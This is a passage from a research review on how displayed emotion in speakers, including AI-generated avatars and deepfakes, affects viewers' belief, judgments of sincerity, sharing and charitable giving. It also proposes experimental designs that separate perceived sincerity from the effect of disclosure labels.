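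David and colleagues found that viewers preferred the neutral delivery whatever the employee said, even though shame might seem to suit an admission of fault and anger an accusation. They explain this by workplace norms, since people expect employees to be calm and professional. Belief in the angry employee rose from 2.74 to 3.46 when viewers learned that a colleague had given the same account, perhaps because his anger now looked like the outrage of someone wrongly accused.

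Viewers' other judgments of the employee did not always match how much they believed him. In the first experiment, emotion made viewers less willing to promote him but had no detectable effect on whether they would fire him. In the second, they believed him more when he admitted fault but were also more inclined to fire him. The second experiment is limited as a test of belief because David and colleagues combined ratings of whether viewers believed the employee with ratings of whether he seemed credible in general. The two ratings were strongly correlated (*r* = 0.78), but the combined score cannot show whether emotion made viewers doubt his story or doubt him as a person.

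Anger and shame are different from distress, so these results don't show that tears would have hurt the employee's credibility too. The University of Queensland reports that rape complainants who showed other emotions were also seen as less credible than distressed ones. The neutral employee also showed some emotion. Viewers rated him 3.70 out of 6 for seeming relaxed, compared with 1.24 for the angry version in the first experiment, and this may have made him seem to have nothing to hide.

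### Felt emotion and belief in false news

Research on felt emotion appears to contradict Phillips and colleagues. Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, reported the survey mentioned earlier, which linked stronger emotions to belief in false news. On a four-point scale, their model estimated belief at 0.50 points above the bottom for people with the least negative emotion and 1.45 points above it for those with the most. They also ran four experiments with a total of 3,884 participants, encouraging some to rely on emotion and others to rely on reason. The emotion group believed false headlines more than the reason group or a control group did, but did not believe real headlines more.

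The experiments show that how people approach a headline can affect whether they believe it. They do not show what an emotional messenger does, because Martel and colleagues did not vary the emotion in the headlines. For their result to predict the effect of a weeping avatar, the tears would have to make viewers more emotional or more reliant on their feelings, and nothing else about the tears could push belief the other way. In symbols, if *a* is the amount by which tears increase felt emotion, *b* is the change in belief for each unit of felt emotion, and *c* is the effect of tears on belief by any other route, such as suspicion, then:

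effect of displayed emotion on belief = (*a* × *b*) + *c*

Suppose that tears raise viewers' sadness by half a point and that each point of sadness adds 2 points of belief, but that the tears also arouse suspicion, which removes 4 points of belief. The net effect of the tears is (0.5 × 2) − 4 = −3 points, so they reduce belief even though the sadness increases it.

Phillips and colleagues found a similar pattern. In both of their new experiments, participants in a more negative mood believed the false claims more, while emotional wording made participants believe them less. Mood did not detectably change the effect of the wording. Something other than mood may explain the first finding, but the two findings are compatible.

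In the second experiment, emotional wording reduced belief by 0.16 points less for the five claims whose emotional versions had aroused clearly more negative emotion than the plain versions in a pretest than for the other five. The paper's discussion reports the opposite, greater scepticism towards the more evocative claims, but the coefficient and the results section both show a smaller loss of belief. Emotional language may therefore reduce belief most when it doesn't make people feel more emotion. Ten claims provide only tentative evidence for this, and the pretest didn't clearly separate felt from displayed emotion. Participants were asked how each statement made them feel but were told to judge how much emotion it communicated.

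### Why the results conflict

The main sets of experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| Research | Source of the emotion | Emotion | Medium | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitschke and colleagues | Rape complainant | Distress | Text or video | More credible |
| David and colleagues | Employee at an inquiry | Anger or shame | Video | Less believed |
| Phillips and colleagues | Wording of a claim | Mixed negative | Text | Less believed |

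Emotion may help some speakers because they are describing their own experience. A complainant's distress could be a consequence of what she describes, whereas outrage in a headline about vaccines is not evidence about vaccines. But the employee was also describing his own experience, and emotion hurt his credibility, so first-hand testimony is not enough for emotion to help, at least when the emotion is anger or shame and the speaker has something to excuse.

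The medium can't explain the conflict either. The employee had a face and a voice, yet emotion made people believe him less, while distress seems to help complainants even when people only read about it. The difference may depend on whether the emotion appears in a person's behaviour or in the choice of words. In a re-enacted acquaintance-rape trial with 217 participants, neutral language led to more guilty verdicts than emotional language, so emotional wording can backfire even in the kind of case where a complainant's tears help. However, the actors played a judge and a lawyer, from whom jurors may expect restraint.

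The evidence best fits the idea that speakers are believed more when they show the emotion people expect. People expect a rape complainant to be upset, an employee at an inquiry to be calm and perhaps a news headline to be sober. The guidance given to mock jurors is especially useful evidence because it changed how they saw calmness without changing the complainant. But this account can explain almost any result after the fact. If the ashamed employee had been more credible, one could have said that people expect a man who has made a serious mistake to look ashamed. To make the account testable, the experimenter should ask a separate group beforehand how they expect each speaker to behave.

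Even then, the effect of showing emotion depends on which outcome is measured. *The 'emotional defendant effect'*, a systematic review of experiments by van Doorn and Kunst, reports that showing emotion may benefit defendants, although they stand accused just as the employee did. The review covers decisions about guilt and sentencing. A judge could give a remorseful man a shorter sentence without believing more of what he said, so this finding need not conflict with the one about the employee.

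A single experiment with a generated woman could separate the main explanations. She would say, either in distress or neutrally, that the operator gave no warning. A caption would introduce her as a villager who lost her home, a rescue officer who was on duty by the river, or a newsreader. If first-hand experience is what matters, tears should increase belief in both the villager and the officer. If expectations matter, and a separate group of participants expects officers to keep their composure, tears should increase belief in the villager and reduce it in the officer. To compare behaviour with wording, researchers could also have the villager deliver a plain and an emotional script, each with and without tears. If the emotional script reduces belief in her while tears increase it, they cannot use experiments on emotional text to predict how a weeping avatar will affect belief.

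## Measuring perceived authenticity and testing what it does

A viewer who doubts the weeping villager may suspect that she is faking her tears or that software made the whole recording. Researchers need to ask about each suspicion separately, because a person can hold one without the other. The judge in the Pelkey case knew the recording was artificial and still called its forgiveness genuine.

### Questions about the emotion and questions about the recording

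Researchers often measure the two together. In one experiment on virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters with social media accounts, participants rated an influencer on three items ("genuine", "authentic" and "seems real to me"), and the researchers averaged the ratings. When participants know that the character is computer-generated, the last item partly measures how realistic the graphics look. The three ratings agreed very closely, but this does little to resolve the problem, because participants may have based all of them on the influencer being computer-generated.

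Better questions already exist. Andrews and colleagues asked separately whether a speaker was sincere, whether she was trustworthy, how sad she was and whether her goal was to persuade, and they decided in advance not to combine the answers into one score. They also asked how appropriate her response was, since a viewer can believe someone is truly upset and still think she is overdoing it. As for the recording, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, asked whether the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes") with "impossible to say" in the middle. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, also asked whether the information in the video was reliable. These questions might be adapted to the villager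 as follows.

| What the viewer judges | Question |
|---|---|
| Sincerity of the emotion | Is the speaker being sincere? |
| Emotion behind the display | How sad is the speaker? |
| Motive | Is the speaker's goal to persuade? |
| Fit with the situation | How appropriate is her response to the flood? |
| Origin of the recording | Is the video a deepfake? |
| Reliability of the content | Was the information in the video reliable? |

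"How sad is the speaker?" is an awkward question about a generated figure, because a viewer who knows that the figure has no feelings could fairly answer "not at all", however convincing its grief looks. It would help to also ask, "Does a real person feel the sadness shown in this video?" The right answer would be yes for an avatar that speaks for a grieving villager, and no for an actress who is pretending to be sad.

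The wording of questions about authenticity needs testing. In their first experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a video of a fictional official confessing to a bribe and asked whether it "shows what actually happened", to learn whether they thought someone had manipulated it. Some participants commented on the noise that the researchers had added to hide part of the confession. Others pointed out that the video showed a man describing a bribe, not the bribe itself, or answered according to whether they believed him. The researchers concluded that the answers were not meaningful.

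It is useful to ask separately whether a video seems reliable and whether it seems fake, because one answer can change without the other. Spearing and colleagues showed participants a video of an AI-generated witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. Participants found the video more reliable when a voiceover introduced her as a respected doctor than when it introduced her as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The introduction made no detectable difference to whether they thought the video was a deepfake.

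Ratings of sincerity can also reflect the quality of the animation. In *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* (Becker, Conduit and colleagues, 2024), viewers found happiness and sadness less genuine when software had blended one photograph into another than when they saw real video or a deepfake. They perceived real videos and deepfakes similarly, so good software may avoid the problem. An experimenter whose avatar scores low on sincerity should still first check whether it moves stiffly.

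### Six experiments on emotional messages about climate change

Andrews and colleagues ran six experiments with nearly 6,400 participants and published their plans for each before collecting the data. All six were about climate change, and the person who got upset was nearly always a fictional woman called Patricia Merrill.

In the first, 865 people read a news article quoting a teacher who worried about bringing children into an uncertain world. In the emotional versions, the teacher was overwhelmed by sadness or fear and had difficulty getting through the day. Participants judged both emotional responses less appropriate than the neutral one, whether the teacher was a man or a woman. But the emotional versions were also longer and included an admission of struggling to cope, and readers may have been reacting to those differences.

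The second experiment, with 1,200 people, was more tightly controlled. Participants read a transcript of a television report in which a mother supported or opposed teaching climate change in schools. In half of the versions, the presenter added that thinking about the issue made the mother cry, while her own words stayed the same. Participants rated her response as more appropriate when their beliefs about climate change fitted her position, but the crying lowered ratings in both groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings fell from 0.67 to 0.58 among people whose beliefs fitted her position and from 0.38 to 0.32 among people whose beliefs did not.

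Next, the researchers asked 1,000 people to judge a journalist who had quoted someone sad, frightened or neutral. The choice of quote had no detectable effect on how credible they found the journalist or how appropriate they found the article. In the fourth experiment, 1,171 people saw one sad message presented as a private text, a comment under a news story, a post on X or a quotation in the news. Andrews and colleagues had expected private messages to seem more sincere than public ones, and quotations chosen by a journalist to seem more sincere than posts. The differences were small and mostly indistinguishable from chance. The experiment had no neutral message for comparison, so it cannot show whether sadness itself made Merrill seem less authentic.

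Andrews and colleagues describe the lower authenticity of emotional messages as a finding of the whole series, but only the last two experiments compared the authenticity of an emotional and a neutral version. Both varied the emotion shown on a face.

Study 5 had 1,001 participants. Two groups saw a screenshot of a TikTok post in which Merrill's face, either sad or neutral, appeared over the blurred cover of a climate report. In both versions she said, in the same words, that she got so sad that she sometimes had trouble getting through the day. The sad face lowered ratings of her sincerity by 0.11 on the 0–1 scale, of the appropriateness of her post by 0.075 and of her trustworthiness by 0.061. A third group read her words as a post on X with no face and rated her more sincere than either of the other groups did, though the change of platform may explain some of that difference.

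The sad face did not make Merrill seem any sadder than the neutral one did. Her words had already made her sadness clear, so the face may have added little, or some viewers may have thought she was acting. Study 6 (*n* = 1,160) helps to settle the matter because Merrill's words were neutral. She said only that she had found a report and that its contents were really important. Here the sad face made her seem sadder by 0.20, and it still lowered sincerity and appropriateness by 0.07 each and trustworthiness by 0.05. A neutral face made no difference to these three ratings compared with no face at all, so the drop came from the sad expression rather than from showing a face.

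These results fit poorly with the idea that people discount displayed emotion because they recognise an attempt to persuade them. Participants in both studies were no more likely to think that Merrill's goal was to persuade when she had a sad face than when she had a neutral one. Their written comments suggest that they instead suspected her of wanting attention, sympathy or "clout", and one called the post "click-baity". A question about persuasion could easily miss this suspicion, so future experiments should also ask about attention-seeking.

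Unfamiliarity with TikTok does not seem to explain the penalty either. TikTok users trusted Merrill more than non-users did when her face was neutral or absent, but not detectably more when she looked sad. Sadness may also have distracted people from the report. Among participants who left a comment in Study 6, 19% of those who saw no face asked for more information about the report, compared with 13% for the neutral face and 8% for the sad one. This evidence is weak because the researchers had not planned the comparison and many participants left no comment.

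Only the first two experiments measured concern about climate change afterwards, and neither found that emotion changed it. Neuroscience News' *Stoic Arguments Change More Minds Than Emotional Pleas* quotes Andrews as saying that participants "were no less worried about climate change" and that the backlash seemed to fall on the speaker. The experiments don't support that headline. In the two that measured climate attitudes, the calm version changed no more minds than the emotional one. Both of those experiments conveyed the emotion in text. Nobody asked the people who saw Merrill's sad face how worried they were afterwards, so it is unclear whether seeming less sincere hurt her cause.

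The evidence is also limited to still photographs of real actors, the topic of climate change and participants in the United States. Merrill was sad about the future and had lost nothing herself. Andrews and colleagues deliberately left out disaster victims, and they note that people are more sympathetic to someone upset by a severe event. Distress generally makes rape complainants more credible, so it may not count against a villager who has lost her home as much as it did against Merrill.

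### Sad faces that viewers know or think are artificial

The experiment on virtual influencers compared human and artificial messengers. 400 US adults aged 18 to 34 each saw one Instagram post for a children's charity, after being told whether the influencer was human or virtual. The influencer either smiled and wrote about relief and cheer, or bowed her head and wrote about sorrow and heartbreak. The language was either formal or informal, and the informal version used slang and "OMG".

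On a seven-point scale, authenticity averaged 3.46 for the human influencer and 2.98 for the virtual one. Judging by the published figures, being sad rather than happy lowered the virtual influencer's authenticity by about 1.1 points but raised the human's by about 0.3. If that holds up, sadness may look false in an avatar where it would not in a person. The virtual influencer did best when she was cheerful and informal, and she outscored the human by about 1.2 points when both wrote that way. Perhaps people expect a cartoonish character to write "OMG" about children in need, and think less of a human who does it.

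This is some of the most direct evidence available on synthetic sadness, but the study compared sadness with happiness and had no neutral version, so sadness may have harmed the virtual influencer or happiness may have helped her. The words also changed along with the face, and the authenticity score mixed sincerity with realism. Stated willingness to donate did not detectably depend on the influencer, the emotion or the language.

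Researchers can also study reactions to artificial faces by showing people real faces and telling them that some are fake. Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake smiles matter less*, showed 30 participants photographs of real people with positive, neutral or negative expressions, each labeled real or fake. Participants rated smiles labeled fake as less positive, and took longer to rate them. Dolan (2024), in *Neurocognitive impact of deepfakes*, reported that the label made no such difference to angry faces, either in the ratings or in recordings of brain activity. The researchers attribute this to possible threats holding people's attention whether or not they are real.

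The method is good because the pictures are real, so flaws in fake images cannot affect the ratings. But participants rated how positive or negative each expression was, not whether it was sincere. They also saw no message, so the study did not test persuasion. It is unclear whether people would respond to distress as they did to the smiles or as they did to the anger. Fear might still affect them because it signals danger, while sadness might not if they think there is nobody to feel sorry for.

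### Disclosure labels and warnings

Disclosing the use of AI may do very little to weaken written arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They attributed it to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so any loss of persuasiveness was probably less than a fifth of the message's effect. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that an AI had written the message, so they had not simply overlooked it.

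The label did call the AI an "expert", which may have offset some distrust. In other studies, labels have reduced persuasion. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments reduced this effect. Labels also seem to weaken images more than policy arguments. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts containing misleading AI-generated images. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations and the label "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label had little effect on whether people said they would share the post.

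One plausible reason for the difference is that learning who wrote an argument for paying athletes doesn't change how good the argument is, whereas a picture of an event is worthless as evidence if the event never took place. Tears are similarly worthless as evidence of a feeling that nobody had, so an AI label should weaken them more than it weakens an argument. Gallegos and colleagues likewise suggest that labels could reduce persuasiveness more if AI persuasion becomes more personal and human-like.

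Even so, viewers may not discard testimony they know is fake. In their second experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake of the official admitting to the bribe and asked whether he was guilty, again on a scale from −3 to 3. Ratings averaged 2.14 with no warning and 0.62 after a warning that the video was a deepfake. A control group that saw a version with the incriminating words drowned out averaged −0.29, so the warning removed about three fifths of the video's influence. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning agreed that the video was fake, and more than half of them still relied on its content to conclude that the official was guilty.

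A more innocent interpretation is possible because the official was fictional. Participants had to decide what a fake video proved about an invented man, and some may have treated his confession as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Spearing and colleagues, whose case was also fictional, found the same partial effect in two experiments with 1,250 people each. Even a warning combined with the voiceover about fraud convictions removed only about half of the witness's influence, compared with a credible witness and no warning.

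None of these experiments on labels and warnings varied emotional delivery. They show that a synthetic speaker can influence people who know it is synthetic, but not whether a weeping speaker would influence them more than a calm one, or whether a label would remove that difference.

### Why a correlation between sincerity and persuasion proves little

If viewers who find the villager's tears sincere also believe her more, her apparent sincerity may be persuading them, but there are other explanations. People who already distrust dam operators may be inclined to credit both her tears and her story. Belief may also come first, since someone convinced that the operator gave no warning has good reason to think her distress is real.

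Randomly assigning the tears does not solve this problem, because chance no more assigns the sincerity ratings than it assigned the mock jurors' credibility ratings. Researchers commonly use mediation analysis here. They estimate how much the tears change sincerity, multiply that by the difference in belief that goes with each point of sincerity, and call the product an indirect effect. An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Half of the viewers are trusting people, who rate the calm villager 80 out of 100 for sincerity and 70 for belief. The other half are suspicious and give her 40 and 50. A difference of 40 points in sincerity goes with a difference of 20 points in belief, or half a point of belief for each point of sincerity. Now suppose that tears lower everyone's sincerity rating by 10 and leave belief exactly where it was:

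indirect effect = −10 × 0.5 = −5

direct effect = total effect − indirect effect = 0 − (−5) = +5

The tears had no effect on belief, either through perceived sincerity or in any other way. Trusting people gave higher ratings on both questions, so the analysis would wrongly suggest that seeming insincere lowered belief in the villager by 5 points and that something else about her tears raised it by the same amount.

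The experiment on virtual influencers relies on this kind of reasoning. Each extra point of perceived authenticity went with 0.46 more points of willingness to donate, and the researchers used this figure to estimate that a cheerful, informal virtual influencer indirectly raised willingness to donate above the level for the human influencer. But people who like charity appeals may give higher ratings on every question. Since none of the experimental changes detectably affected willingness to donate, the argument depends mostly on this correlation. With only 50 people for each version of the post, the experiment could also have missed a real effect.

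An outcome can also change without a change in the variable measured to explain it. Clark and Lewandowsky gave some participants only a general warning that deepfakes exist. The warning did not make them more likely to think that the official's video was a deepfake, yet their average rating of his guilt was 0.73, compared with 2.14 among those given no warning. Assuming that warnings work by convincing people that a video is fake would not explain this drop.

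### Randomising both the emotion and a cue to its sincerity or origin

To test whether sincerity matters, the experimenter has to change it. Viewers could see the calm or the tearful villager, and chance could also decide what they learn about the recording. One caption might say that she recorded her message once and posted it, and another that she recorded it several times and chose the version she liked best. Andrews and colleagues explain that people find emotion less sincere when it looks effortful rather than spontaneous, so the second caption should cast doubt on the tears. Both captions have to appear with both clips, and the quantity of interest is again an interaction:

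(distressed − neutral, after one take) − (distressed − neutral, after several takes)

The caption about several takes might make the villager's whole story sound rehearsed and less believable, but this effect cancels out if it is the same for both clips.

To vary what viewers believe about the clips' origin, the experimenter can follow Eiserbeck and colleagues and describe the same clips as real to some viewers and as AI-generated to others. The description should state what the AI made. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers distrust such headlines even when they are true or written by humans, because they assume that AI did all the work. A third description could therefore say that the face and voice are generated but that a real villager gave the account and wept as she gave it. Viewers could then believe that the recording is synthetic without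 assuming that the emotion is insincere. Anyone who sees a false description needs to be told the truth afterwards, as Clark and Lewandowsky's participants were.

Spearing and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly the right structure, randomising both the warning and the witness's credibility. Replacing the credibility manipulation with a calm or tearful delivery would produce the missing study. Their work also shows why cues need a pretest. When they earlier tried to make the witness less credible by giving her an Indian accent, British participants found her more reliable than when she had a British accent. The researchers suspect that flaws in a synthetic voice are easier to hear in a familiar accent.

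With a cue that works, the results could fall into several patterns.

| Effect of tears on belief when the cue supports their sincerity | Effect when the cue casts doubt on it | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | None | Viewers treat tears as evidence, and only sincere tears count |
| Increase | Same increase | Tears work without seeming sincere, perhaps by spreading sadness |
| None | Decrease | Doubtful tears arouse suspicion and backfire |
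| Decrease | Same decrease | Tears seem out of place even when sincere |
| None | None | Tears add little, or opposing reactions cancel out |

A separate group should rate sincerity to confirm that the cue changed it. If it did not, finding that the tears had the same effect with and without the cue shows only that the cue failed. If sincerity fell sharply and the effect of the tears stayed the same, sincerity ratings are a poor guide to persuasion, however strongly the two correlate. But showing that the effect stayed the same requires ruling out an interaction, which takes far more participants than detecting the effect of tears alone.

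A single cue can't prove that perceived sincerity was responsible. A caption saying that the villager's video took several takes may also make her seem vain, and viewers may dislike vain people more when they cry. The experimenter should try several cues that have little in common except their effect on perceived sincerity, such as a neighbour's remark that she never cries or a note that a campaign group coached her. If the effect of the tears shrinks most with the cues that lower perceived sincerity most, vanity becomes a poor explanation.

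Comparing the three descriptions of origin would show whether tears persuade only when viewers think the emotion or the footage is real. If tears increase belief for the real recording and for the generated likeness of a real villager, but not for an invented one, viewers need a person who felt the emotion but not genuine footage. If tears increase belief only for the real recording, viewers need genuine footage too. If tears increase belief just as much when viewers know that nobody wept, disclosing that the villager is synthetic will not remove the advantage her tears give her.

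## Measuring sharing, giving and other actions

Someone may send a friend the clip of the weeping villager while doubting its claim that the dam operator gave no warning. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, explains that people share misinformation they believe, but also knowingly spread falsehoods when they expect social rewards or find the material entertaining. Strong partisans may do so to help their side. In *Motivations for (Not) Sharing Deepfakes on Social Media*, 1,035 Americans each watched one of ten popular deepfakes. Most would not share it because it had no personal relevance to them. Those who would share it mostly enjoyed it and wanted to entertain others, and neither reason requires believing that the video is real.

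In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), participants were less willing to share images they judged to be deepfakes than images they judged to be real. Sharing therefore tends to correlate with belief, but too weakly for researchers to infer one from the other.

Asking people about accuracy can change what they then share, which is a problem when a study measures both in the same person. Wang, Jin and Li (2025), in *Good news or bad news?*, found that 40 Chinese high school students were less willing to share headlines after a prompt about accuracy than before it. However, a study in Colombia, *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes* (2024), found that such a prompt reduced people's intention to share false headlines but not a deepfake video. The headlines concerned an mpox emergency and the video was harmless,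 so the difference may be unrelated to the video format.

Asking viewers whether the villager is telling the truth before asking whether they would share her clip acts as an accuracy prompt. If tears make people share without thinking, the first question could remove the effect that the second is meant to detect. Asking about sharing first helps, but people who have just said they would share a clip may be reluctant to admit that they doubt it. It is safer to ask a random half of the participants about belief and the other half about sharing, although this requires about twice as many people.

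### Intentions, feeds, platforms and money

The cheapest measure is stated intention. Wang and colleagues used a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely to share) to 6 (extremely likely). The question should be about the specific clip shown. *Infodemic*, a study of news sharing, averaged four items, of which only one concerned the stories participants had just read. The others concerned habits, such as "I plan to share news stories on Facebook regularly". Answers to the four items correlated strongly (*r* = 0.84), but one tearful clip is unlikely to change a habit, so averaging the items could hide an effect on sharing that clip.

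A simulated feed is more realistic. Participants scroll through an imitation social media page where the villager's clip competes with other posts, and the software records what they watch and whether they press the share button. Tears might increase sharing by making people stop scrolling, an effect that an experiment would miss if it made everyone watch the whole clip. But participants know that no friend will receive the post, so they have no reason to expect thanks or embarrassment.

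Platform data record what people actually did. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that 5.86% of election-related images were deepfakes, and that harmful deepfakes accounted for only 0.12% of views on X. Posts with deepfakes also drew fewer views than other posts, whatever the political leaning of the account. But the accounts that post deepfakes may have fewer followers, so this doesn't show that being fake reduces an image's reach. According to *Synthetic politics*, a study of X during the 2024 US presidential election, about 10% of users shared 80% of the AI-generated images. The average participant in an experiment may therefore be a poor predictor of a clip's reach. If a messenger's tears affect only the heaviest sharers, they may change the clip's reach a lot but barely change the experiment's average sharing rate.

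Donations have the advantage of costing the participant money. The experimenter could pay viewers $10 and let them give part of it to flood victims. But this measures willingness to help, and a viewer might give generously even while thinking that the operator did sound the siren.

### Whether emotional content spreads further

The usual evidence comes from large collections of posts. Van der Linden and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 125,000 true and false stories that about 3 million people shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. False stories spread further and faster, and provoked more surprise, fear and disgust. Phillips and colleagues saw a similar pattern in likes and reposts, even though emotional wording reduced belief. Studies disagree about which emotions increase engagement. Wang and colleagues cite a study of nearly 7,000 *New York Times* articles in which positive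 articles were more likely to be shared, and another study in which negative posts drew more engagement on Facebook.

Most of this research concerns wording, and nearly all of it is correlational. A plane crash is more upsetting and more important than a council meeting, so people may share a story about it because it is important rather than because it is upsetting. Experiments can have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues asked 53 students to rate 40 headlines. The students were more willing to share positive headlines (3.66 out of 6) than negative ones (3.00), with no detectable difference overall between true and false headlines. The researchers had matched the headlines for familiarity and for how exciting they were, but one positive headline was about a son who had cared for his sick mother for 12 years, and one negative headline accused a kindergarten teacher of force-feeding a boy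 birth control pills. Students may have preferred to be seen sharing the first story.

*Domain-specific emotional effects of deepfakes on news-sharing behaviour* comes closer to isolating the effect of emotion in a synthetic picture. In two online experiments, with 487 and 479 participants, the researchers used the language model GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion to vary how negative an image was while keeping the news context the same. Negative images increased people's intention to share political news but not entertainment news. Replacing a negative image with a less negative one reduced the intention to share political news, even among people initially inclined to share it.

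*Survey Experiment on News Sharing Behavior Generated by AI* (2024), which appears to be an earlier report of the same work, said that replacing the image could reduce sharing in both domains. The contrast between politics and entertainment is therefore less certain than the finding that negative images encourage people to share political news. The result for people who were initially inclined to share also calls for caution, because people selected for a high first answer tend to give a lower one the second time, even if nothing has changed. The fair comparison is with similar people who rate the original image twice.

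The experiments varied the emotional tone of a whole picture, which can come from the setting or the event shown as well as from a face. We can't tell from them whether people would be more likely to share a clip of a politician crying than a clip of the same politician speaking calmly.

### Crying fathers and forgotten birthdays

Synthetic distress is already common on social media. In *Don't Let Fake Father-Daughter Hospital Scenes Put Your Judgment In A Coma*, published by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Thompson (2026) described a genre of AI-generated TikTok videos in which a young father in work clothes sits at a hospital bedside, holding his unconscious daughter's hand. His first word is almost always "Please". He wipes away tears, asks for prayers and invites viewers to follow his account for updates. A single account often features several fathers, and one account later switched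 to posting about outdoor lighting and then to advertising bras and cosmetics.

Most of the videos carry the label "Contains AI-generated media", yet the comments are full of prayers. Thompson takes this to mean that the commenters did not realise the scenes were fictional. Some probably missed the label, but others may have seen it and written a prayer anyway, since commenting takes little effort. Miotto, Priante and Li (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, found that measures such as labels did not affect engagement with deepfakes, though that part of their study was observational.

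In March 2026, a Facebook page posted an AI-generated video of a toddler crying "Daddy" as he approached a flag-draped coffin. The caption linked the scene to the war with Iran. PolitiFact reported that the video had 1.1 million views by the next day and that copycat versions followed. Nobody posted a version in which the boy stayed calm, so the number of views doesn't measure how much his crying contributed to the video's reach.

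The same is true of Miskolczi's *The illusion of reality*, which analysed 146 images from 12 public Facebook pages and 8,922 comments on them. Setionago (2026) reported the study for the news site PsyPost in September, in *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive*. The images showed old couples celebrating anniversaries, lonely pensioners, workers whose birthdays everyone had forgotten, and similar subjects. Only 520 comments were sceptical or critical. Of these, 84 questioned only how someone had made the object in the picture, so about 5% of all comments doubted the image itself.

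This does not mean that 95% of viewers were fooled, since people who recognise a fake may scroll past without commenting. Setionago notes that the study cannot establish how many commenters believed the images or were being ironic. Miskolczi inferred cognitive biases from the wording of the comments and did not measure sharing. The captions may have mattered more than the pictures. Images about birthdays made up about 7% of the sample, but birthday wishes made up 22% of the comments, perhaps because the captions complained that nobody had sent any. The count of wishes may be too high because it came from a keyword search that included "love".

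### How a less believable clip can mislead more people

Suppose that the villager's claim is false and the operator did give a warning. Tears make each viewer less likely to believe her but more likely to share the clip. Let *s* be the proportion of viewers who share it and *k* the number of new people who see it because of each share. Every viewer then brings in *s* × *k* new viewers on average, each of those brings in *s* × *k* more, and so on. If *s* × *k* is below 1, the total is:

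total viewers = first viewers / (1 − *s* × *k*)

Multiplying this by the proportion who believe the claim gives the number of people misled. The table uses invented figures, with 10,000 first viewers and 15 new viewers per share.

| | Neutral clip | Distressed clip |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers who believe the claim | 50% | 40% |
| Viewers who share the clip | 4% | 5% |
| New viewers brought in by each viewer | 0.60 | 0.75 |
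| Total viewers | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Total people misled | 12,500 | 16,000 |

Tears raise sharing by only one percentage point, but the increase compounds with each round of sharing, so the false claim reaches 60% more people. It misleads 28% more people, even though each viewer is less likely to believe it. Researchers who measured only belief would conclude that the tears had made the clip less harmful.

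The conclusion depends on *k*, the number of new people each share reaches. If *k* were only 5, the neutral clip would mislead 6,250 people and the distressed one about 5,330. With these rates of belief and sharing, the distressed clip misleads more people than the neutral one only if *k* is above about 11. Experiments on individuals cannot measure *k*, so researchers also need platform data.

The formula also oversimplifies by assuming that later viewers behave like the first ones and that nobody sees the clip twice. It leaves out what people write when they share the clip. A viewer who passes it on with the comment "look at this terrible acting" will spread the clip without spreading the belief, so a questionnaire should ask what message people would add.

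### Sad faces and donations

Charity appeals provide some of the cleanest evidence on how displayed emotion affects action. In *The Face of Need*, Small and Verrochi (2009) photographed a boy and a girl looking happy, neutral and sad, and put the pictures on otherwise similar fliers for children's cancer research. They gave the fliers to 151 students and university staff who had just received $10 for taking part in other studies. Participants could put any of the money in an envelope, which they sealed and returned even if it was empty.

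Of those who saw a sad face, 77.4% gave something, compared with 52.0% for the neutral face and 52.1% for the happy one. The average gift was $2.49 for the sad face, $1.38 for the neutral face and $1.37 for the happy one. Among people who gave, the amount did not detectably depend on the expression, so the sad face seems to have worked mainly by persuading more people to give. The design isolates the effect of the face, and people gave real money. However, there were only two children and about 50 people for each expression, so the estimated 25-point effect is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published percentages, runs from roughly 8 to 43 points.

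A second experiment, with 130 people, suggested that emotional contagion was involved. People who saw the sad face felt sadder themselves (2.38 out of 5, compared with 1.80 for the neutral face) and more sympathetic towards the child (4.22 out of 7, compared with 3.39). In a third experiment, the sad face no longer increased sympathy when people were analysing other information about the charity.

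Later research casts doubt on the effect on giving. Kang, Leliveld and Ferraro (2022) ran five studies with 2,141 participants for *The impact of facial emotional expression on the effectiveness of charitable advertisements*. According to the summary in Koutsoupia's *Facial Emotion in Charity Ads* (2026), sad faces increased both sympathy and the suspicion of manipulation, but did not significantly increase donations compared with happy or neutral faces. Sad faces also worsened attitudes towards the campaign, though less so when the picture took up less of the advertisement. A researcher who measured only donations would miss this effect on attitudes. The larger body of data deserves more weight, so a charity should not expect a 25-point gain from a sad photograph.

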